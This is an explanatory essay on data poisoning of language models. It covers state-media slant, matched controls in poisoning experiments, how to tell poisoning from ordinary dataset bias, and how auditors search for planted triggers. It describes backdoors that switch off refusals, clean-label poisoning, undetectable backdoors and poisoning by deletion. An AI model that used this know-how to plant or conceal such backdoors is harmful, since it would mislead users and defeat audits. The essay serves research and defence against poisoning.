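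Unlike the brand preferences, this slant survived post-training, possibly because the post-training was in English while the questions were in Chinese. Llama 2's earlier training had also included little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles could influence it more than they would a model trained on a large Chinese corpus. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, however slight the difference.

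For commercial models, the researchers had to compare answers across languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, one in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs, but only about half the time when the question wasn't about China. GPT-3.5 had no web search, so retrieval can't explain the difference. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, several models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the audits on current models and found the same pattern, along with much higher rates of memorised state media text.

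The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and people who write in different languages may hold different views for reasons other than state control. Together with the Llama experiment, it is still fairly good evidence that state media have already affected commercial models through training. This may not count as poisoning, because governments wrote most of the text for human readers. Waight and colleagues note that the mechanism resembles data poisoning but doesn't require any intent to influence a model.

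The same kind of text can also influence a model's answers through retrieval. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media to help them answer questions about disputed territories, the answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English.

### A present danger or an unproven one

People who see training-data propaganda as a present danger stress that it is cheap to produce and hard to trace. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank, set up by an advertising firm with Israeli government money, whose website published over half a million words in nine days to influence chatbots. The column warns that once such text becomes training data, its source disappears and nobody can check it. *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), from the Foundation for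 Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes an event where FDD speakers argued that news publishers who block AI crawlers leave a gap for authoritarian state media. Their argument fits the pattern that Li and colleagues found in English pages.

Some developers already act on the risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so even text by private citizens in Russia leans towards the official line.

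Alyukov and colleagues think the danger is exaggerated, because a chatbot repeats the propaganda only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. They add that Kremlin campaigns often inflate their own influence to justify their budgets, so alarm about them can help the propagandists. The evidence on the Pravda network favours the sceptics so far, because no audit has shown that a model learned the network's claims. But most of those audits tested models whose training data probably ended before the network had more than a few pages in Common Crawl. Testing models trained on crawls from late 2025 onwards, with web search turned off, would be much more informative.

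For a more direct test, researchers could adapt the Chinese experiment by training one copy of an open model on Pravda articles and a matched control on accurate reports of the same events. They would then put both through post-training and ask them about the stories without web access. Accurate reports may also be a defence. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more false answers where reliable sources are scarce, and that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

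## Telling poisoning from ordinary dataset bias

Scripted Chinese news changed a language model's answers even though it was written for human readers. So we need to ask both what caused a model's bias and whether anyone planted it. In an experiment, researchers know who added the poison and can use good controls to establish whether it caused the change they measured. With a commercial chatbot, they can measure the bias but don't know whether anyone planted it. That is much harder to establish, and for some kinds of bias the finished model may hold no evidence of where the bias came from.

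### What a matched control rules out

Further training changes a model, whatever the new text contains. The model may forget some of what it knew or stop answering in the requested form. Researchers who compare a poisoned model only with the original will mistake these side effects for effects of the poison. A matched control goes through the same training without the poison, so it should have the same side effects.

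Tian and Rizoiu measured how much this matters. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on documents that named Beijing as the capital of Spain, and a control on the same documents with Madrid. They then tested both copies and the original on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The original answered 77.354% correctly, the control 73.280% and the poisoned copy 72.967%. The poisoned copy's loss splits into two parts:

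poisoned − original = (control − original) + (poisoned − control)

−4.387 = −4.074 + (−0.313)

The copy poisoned with the false capital scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below its control. The 95% interval for the difference from the control runs from −0.86 to +0.24, so that difference may well be zero. Comparing the poisoned copy only with the original would therefore overstate the effect of the false capital. The result was similar for models trained on true or false statements about which side of the body the spleen is on. The poisoned copy scored 8.0 points below the original but only 0.2 below its control.

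Comparing a poisoned model with the original can also hide an effect. When Tian and Rizoiu put five worked examples before each question, the original scored 72.07% and the copy poisoned with the false capital scored 72.08%. The control scored 73.24%, which was 1.16 points above the poisoned copy, a difference too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

Written answers can mislead in the same way. In another test, a poisoned Llama 3.1 model had to pick one of two groups of cities and answer with a single letter. It gave no valid answer to 648 of 768 prompts, and most of those failures contained passages copied from its training text. These failures are not evidence that the false facts damaged the model, because the control model trained on true facts failed on all 768 prompts.

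The poison was still harmful. After training on false statements about the spleen, the model preferred the planted answer in all 12 targeted questions about the organ's position. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen. Two of them ask where it is, and the poisoned model answered both correctly.

### Why one clean model isn't enough

Tian and Rizoiu repeated the test with the false Spanish capital twice more, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. In one repeat, the poisoned model again scored 0.3 points below its control. In the other, it scored 10.4 points above, because the control had fallen to 61.1%. That gap was presumably a fluke, since false statements about Madrid are unlikely to improve a model's general knowledge. If the poisoned model had instead scored 10.4 points below its control, the result would have looked like strong evidence of harm.

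A second clean model shows how much disagreement to expect by chance. Tian and Rizoiu used one in the game where a program guesses a country's capital from a model's answers. Call the clean models A and B and the poisoned model P. For any two models X and Y, T(X, Y) is the share of boards on which the program picks the true capital with X's answers but the planted one with Y's. The excess is then

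Excess = T(A, P) − ½ × [T(A, B) + T(B, A)]

Suppose that on 12 of 100 boards, model A picks the true capital and model P picks the planted one. Between the clean models, A picks the true capital and B the planted one on 3 boards, and the reverse happens on 5. About four of the 12 changes would therefore probably have happened without the poisoning, and counting them all would overstate its effect. The excess is 12 − ½ × (3 + 5) = 8 percentage points.

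In the smallest model, with 1,000 false statements per country, the excess averaged 8.9 points with A as the starting point and 11.2 with B. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were 3.1 and 2.7 points. The two starting points give fairly similar averages, but in the smallest model the gap between them varied a lot across the three runs (standard deviation 6.3 points), so a single extra clean model gives only a rough idea of the noise. The measure may also subtract slightly too much when A is the starting point. A and P shared a random seed and B didn't, so A and P may have disagreed less by chance than A and B did.

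### Which experiments had good controls

Most of the main experiments had some comparison model, but few had one that differed from the poisoned model only in the falsehood or slant.

| Experiment | What the comparison model trained on | Comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues, vaccine claims | Ordinary text from The Pile | Accurate articles in the same style, and a second clean model |
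| Zhang, Rando and colleagues, false comparisons | A corpus without the poison | True answers in the same chat format |
| Churina and colleagues, false facts | Truthful texts about the same facts | A control for the 7-billion-parameter model |
| Tian and Rizoiu, false capitals | True statements in the same positions | A truthful control for the runs that mixed in instruction tuning |
| Chen, He and colleagues, political outlook | Answers with the opposite slant | Balanced answers on the same topic |
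| Bowen and colleagues, slant on Joe Biden | None (they scored each model before and after training) | Neutral answers about Biden |
| Abbas and colleagues, hostility towards AAVE | Ordinary examples or nothing (the paper is unclear) | AAVE requests with harmless answers |
| Waight and colleagues, scripted Chinese news | Other state-controlled news, or random web pages | Independent reports of the same events |

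These gaps matter most where the effect is small, as with the 4.8-point rise in harmful passages, and less where it is as large as GPT-3.5's move to the right on guns. The best comparisons keep the subject the same and change only the slant, as Yan and colleagues did with Biden and Graham and colleagues did with economics.

### Slants that nobody planted

A company releases only one version of a model, so outside experiments there is no control trained on different data to compare it with. A slant in that model isn't good evidence of poisoning, since ordinary text produces slants too.

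In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from American news outlets and from Reddit, and removed posts that a classifier rated as hateful. They then took two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued pretraining a separate copy of each on each of the six collections. The collections were about the same size, and only the text differed between copies. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left on the Political Compass test, and right-leaning text generally moved them to the right.

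Most of the shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's score on social questions by an average of 1.60 on a scale from −10 to 10, and news changed it by 0.64. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took the score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. More text and longer training didn't push the model towards either extreme. In another test, Feng and colleagues split their collections into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre, so they had picked up a change in public debate that nobody had deliberately planted in the data.

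The slants also affected how well the models detected hate speech. Models trained on left-leaning text were somewhat better at recognising hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were somewhat better at recognising it against men and white people. A platform that saw only this pattern in its moderation system might suspect tampering.

The corpora behind recent models lean in one direction as well. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six training sets and had two language models sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral:

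| Training data | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining (The Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

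The true ratios may be higher, because on a test set of news articles the sorting found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the policy positions in the training data with those in the models' answers on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. To get a stable reading, they asked for 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements, varying the wording. The positions in the answers correlated strongly with those in the training data, at 0.88 on average (the maximum is 1).

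This evidence that each corpus shaped its own model is weaker than it looks. The four pretraining corpora take very similar positions (their average correlation with one another is 0.96), so a model would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues say the result doesn't establish causation. Together with the experiment by Feng and colleagues, though, it makes ordinary data a sufficient explanation for a mild left-leaning slant, without poisoning.

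### When a trigger is just another pattern

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues the stronger claim that, for image classifiers, no general method could separate planted patterns from natural ones. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a trigger switches on. Defenders usually look for backdoors by searching the training data for outliers, and the paper uses two examples to show why this can fail.

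In one example, the researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left every label correct. A classifier trained on the result became more likely to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. The other example involved no tampering. ImageNet has a category for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a normally trained classifier label it "tennis ball". Both classifiers had learned to associate an object with a label, and the first counts as poisoned only because someone had altered its training pictures.

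*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a wider search of image classifiers trained on clean data, which found natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that somebody planted it.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that a poisoner can exploit the assumption:

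- Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples look different inside the model. An attacker who knows this can design examples that don't.
- Some assume that a trigger is small or has a certain shape, which the hats were not.
- Some assume that poisoned examples make the model worse at its normal work. Correctly labelled poison needn't do so.
- Some assume that every important pattern has more examples behind it than a poisoner could plant. In real data, many useful patterns are rare.

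They propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. A pattern's strength is the improvement from one more example of it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is a model's average performance on examples with the pattern when its training data contains k other such examples. To illustrate the idea, the researchers put a red square in 1% of the images in a small dataset and trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of it. Training that many large language models would be infeasible, but the researchers also developed an approximation that needs less computation.

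### How far the argument reaches into text

The core of the argument applies to text as well as images. If a thousand web pages call a drug dangerous, a rival company or a thousand frightened patients might have written them. If the words are the same, training on them produces the same model, so no test of that model can reveal who wrote the pages.

Investigators usually know more about text than about pictures, because they can check a claim against the facts, and web pages have addresses and dates. This helps with some targets more than others. Ordinary writers don't produce gibberish after one particular phrase, so a model that does was almost certainly trained on something odd. A false claim about a drug is easy to identify as false, but it may come from an honest mistake. Ideologies and stereotypes are the hardest cases, because ordinary text contains so many of them. Models already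 show prejudice against African American Vernacular English without any poisoning, so poison that strengthened it would leave more of the same kind of bias.

For the same reason, the assumption that the planted pattern is the strongest one suits odd triggers much better than stereotypes. Khaddaj and colleagues defend it by arguing that if some natural pattern were stronger, an attacker could use that one instead. That argument makes sense for a defender who wants to stop manipulation, but it doesn't help an investigator determine whether a particular slant was deliberate.

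An attacker who controls the training itself, and so poisons the model rather than the data, can hide even better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer could give a classifier a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use, while the model looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure wouldn't be enough to rule out a backdoor, because the trainer could manipulate the random numbers used in training.

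### Possible signs of a planted bias

Even if examining a model can't prove that someone planted a bias, some features, such as a narrow target, might make poisoning a more likely explanation. Training on slanted answers about Biden hardly changed models' answers about other politicians, whereas ordinary political text tends to shift answers on many subjects together. But models also make isolated errors about obscure people and companies, because a single careless article may be most of the training text about them. A broad slant doesn't rule out poisoning, since training on a thousand answers about gender changed models' answers about race and guns.

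Dependence on a trigger is strong evidence of poisoning if the trigger is meaningless, but weak evidence if it is a dialect, a language or a name. For example, commercial models give more favourable answers about China's government when the question is in Chinese. This looks just like the effect of a planted trigger, but differences between Chinese and English text are enough to produce it.

A mismatch with the corpus would be more informative. If 90% of the documents on a subject state the truth and the model still repeats the falsehood, something else must have taught it. But the investigator needs the data from every training stage. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by less than two to one in Olmo 3's pretraining data, but by more than six to one in its instruction data. Someone who looked only at the pretraining data might find the finished model suspiciously far to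 the left, when the published instruction data is the likelier explanation. A claim's absence from the corpus isn't conclusive either, because models can pick up a preference from answers that never mention it.

Many copies of one text, or a sudden surge of pages on a subject, may point to coordination, but news agencies and breaking news produce the same patterns. A dataset can also change suddenly because text disappears from it, as Li and colleagues found when independent broadcasters blocked crawlers. An attacker could poison a dataset this way by removing accurate documents, which would leave no false ones for an investigator to find. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion.

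If poisoning is rare, even a fairly good sign of it will appear mostly in cases of ordinary bias. Suppose one biased answer in 1,000 comes from poisoning, and a sign appears in 90% of those answers and 5% of the others. Among 100,000 biased answers, the sign would appear in 90 caused by poisoning and 4,995 caused by ordinary bias, so fewer than 2% of the answers with the sign would come from poisoning. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of biased answers poisoning really causes. Combining several independent signs would help, and evidence from outside the model, such as a leaked contract or a network of sites with one owner, would help much more.

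### Searching a model for its trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) tested how well an auditor could check for poisoning with only the finished model. They built about 800 poisoned models from six open ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a matched clean control for each setup. The auditor can inspect the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

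The best method was to insert each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and rank the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17, so an auditor who checked only the top three would have missed it in the other 11 (39%). Three methods used a more elaborate search, following the model's gradients to find effective inputs, but never found the trigger.

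Real auditors would probably do worse, because the list always included the trigger and the researchers inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Most of the models had also trained on data with a 10% poison rate, along with copies of the same requests without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that such clean contrasting data can strengthen a trigger, so these triggers may have been easier to find.

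False alarms are the other problem. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another test of that model, the trigger ranked 345th because so many ordinary tokens worked better. The headline score counts triggers found in poisoned models and doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for clean ones.

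Hughes and colleagues reduced the false alarms with a second measurement, σ, of how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect a behaviour such as refusal. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the model's usual refusal mechanism, so σ falls. For each candidate c they calculated

ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. This is promising, but the filter separates planted triggers from other inputs that break a model's safety training. It has not been shown to separate a planted prejudice from one the model learned from ordinary text.

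The attack closest to that case had no special trigger word. The researchers trained models to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and the poisoned models were negative in 55% to 100% of their answers about him. A search through tokens won't find this attack unless the auditor already suspects the target. The near-zero rates reported for comparison come from prompts that didn't mention Musk, and the judge counted only negativity towards him, so those rates don't show how negative an unpoisoned model would have been about him, which an auditor would need to know.

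The effect of a planted trigger can also spread to related phrases, making it resemble an ordinary association. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers planted various phrases for Joe Biden as triggers to switch off refusals. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then switched them off too, in up to 97% of cases. An auditor might reasonably conclude that the model had a general bias involving American presidents.

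In the benchmark, models poisoned to be negative also scored up to 10 points differently from their clean controls on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while their other scores barely changed. This difference could be a warning sign, but an auditor would need a clean control to measure it, and Hughes and colleagues assume that auditors won't have one.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

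An investigator with access to the training data can look for the source of an answer, most simply by searching for the claim. Ceron and colleagues describe several tools for searching and counting text in open corpora. They also describe a study by Xu and colleagues that used one of these tools to collect documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases, then compared the documents' positions with the models'. A search can find documents that make the same claim, but it can't show that they caused the answer. It also misses poison that never states the claim.

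The other approach is to ask how the model's answer would change if certain documents had been missing from its training data. Retraining without them would answer this directly but takes too much computation for large models, so researchers estimate the effect. This is difficult when many documents repeat the same claim. Suppose that 1,000 false documents and 1,000 true ones cover a subject, and that the model's answers follow their balance. Removing one false document lowers the probability of the false answer from 50% to 49.97%, while removing all 1,000 lowers it to zero. Scoring documents one at a time could therefore suggest that none of them matters. Researchers would have to score them in groups and guess which documents belong together.

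For commercial models, outsiders can only test for memorised text. Waight and colleagues gave such models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of them correctly. They completed phrases from general Chinese web text no more often. A failed completion is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, since models evidently fail on most text of any kind. It is unclear how often any of these methods would miss planted misinformation. Even a perfect method would only identify the documents, and the investigator would still have to find out why someone wrote them.

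### Whether intent should matter

Fendley and colleagues, like NIST, count something as poisoning only if an adversary is behind it. But the writer's motive has no effect on training if the examples are the same. Suppose a company hires two people to write example answers. One wants the chatbot to disparage a politician, and the other dislikes him and doesn't notice that this affects the tone of the answers. If both write the same 50 answers, the company gets the same model. A reviewer may not object to either set, especially if every answer is accurate. Fendley and colleagues call the deliberate version "clean label" poisoning, meaning that a person checking the examples would judge them correct.

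This is a good argument for ignoring intent when the aim is to protect users. Bad advice harms a patient just as much when the error was unintentional, and the developer has to fix the same data either way. Testing a chatbot's output also doesn't require finding out who wrote the training data.

Intent matters more for predicting what happens next. A careless annotator will probably keep making similar mistakes, and a filter that catches them once should continue to work. A saboteur can study the filter and change tactics, as Khaddaj and colleagues describe for defences that look for outliers. Finding one planted answer is also a reason to distrust everything else from that contributor, including work that looks fine. A company can retrain a careless annotator but has to keep a saboteur away from the data.

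State media fall between the two cases. Waight and colleagues describe their effect as "institutional influence" over how training data is produced, a term that applies whether or not anyone intended to influence language models. They also warn that governments now have more reason to use their control of the media to shape training data. If an official ordered the same articles as last year, but this time partly to influence chatbots, the identical text would change from ordinary dataset bias to data poisoning.

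Intent alone isn't enough to identify poisoning either. Developers deliberately choose data to shape their models' behavior, and the team behind TildeOpen removed Russian state propaganda for that reason. People call this curation because the developer has the authority to decide and can tell users about it. Ceron and colleagues ask for documentation of what the data contains rather than for politically balanced corpora, which they consider unattainable. Documentation wouldn't reveal motives, but it would let outsiders check whether a model's slant matches its known data. A slant that the known data didn't explain would then be a better reason to look for a poisoner.
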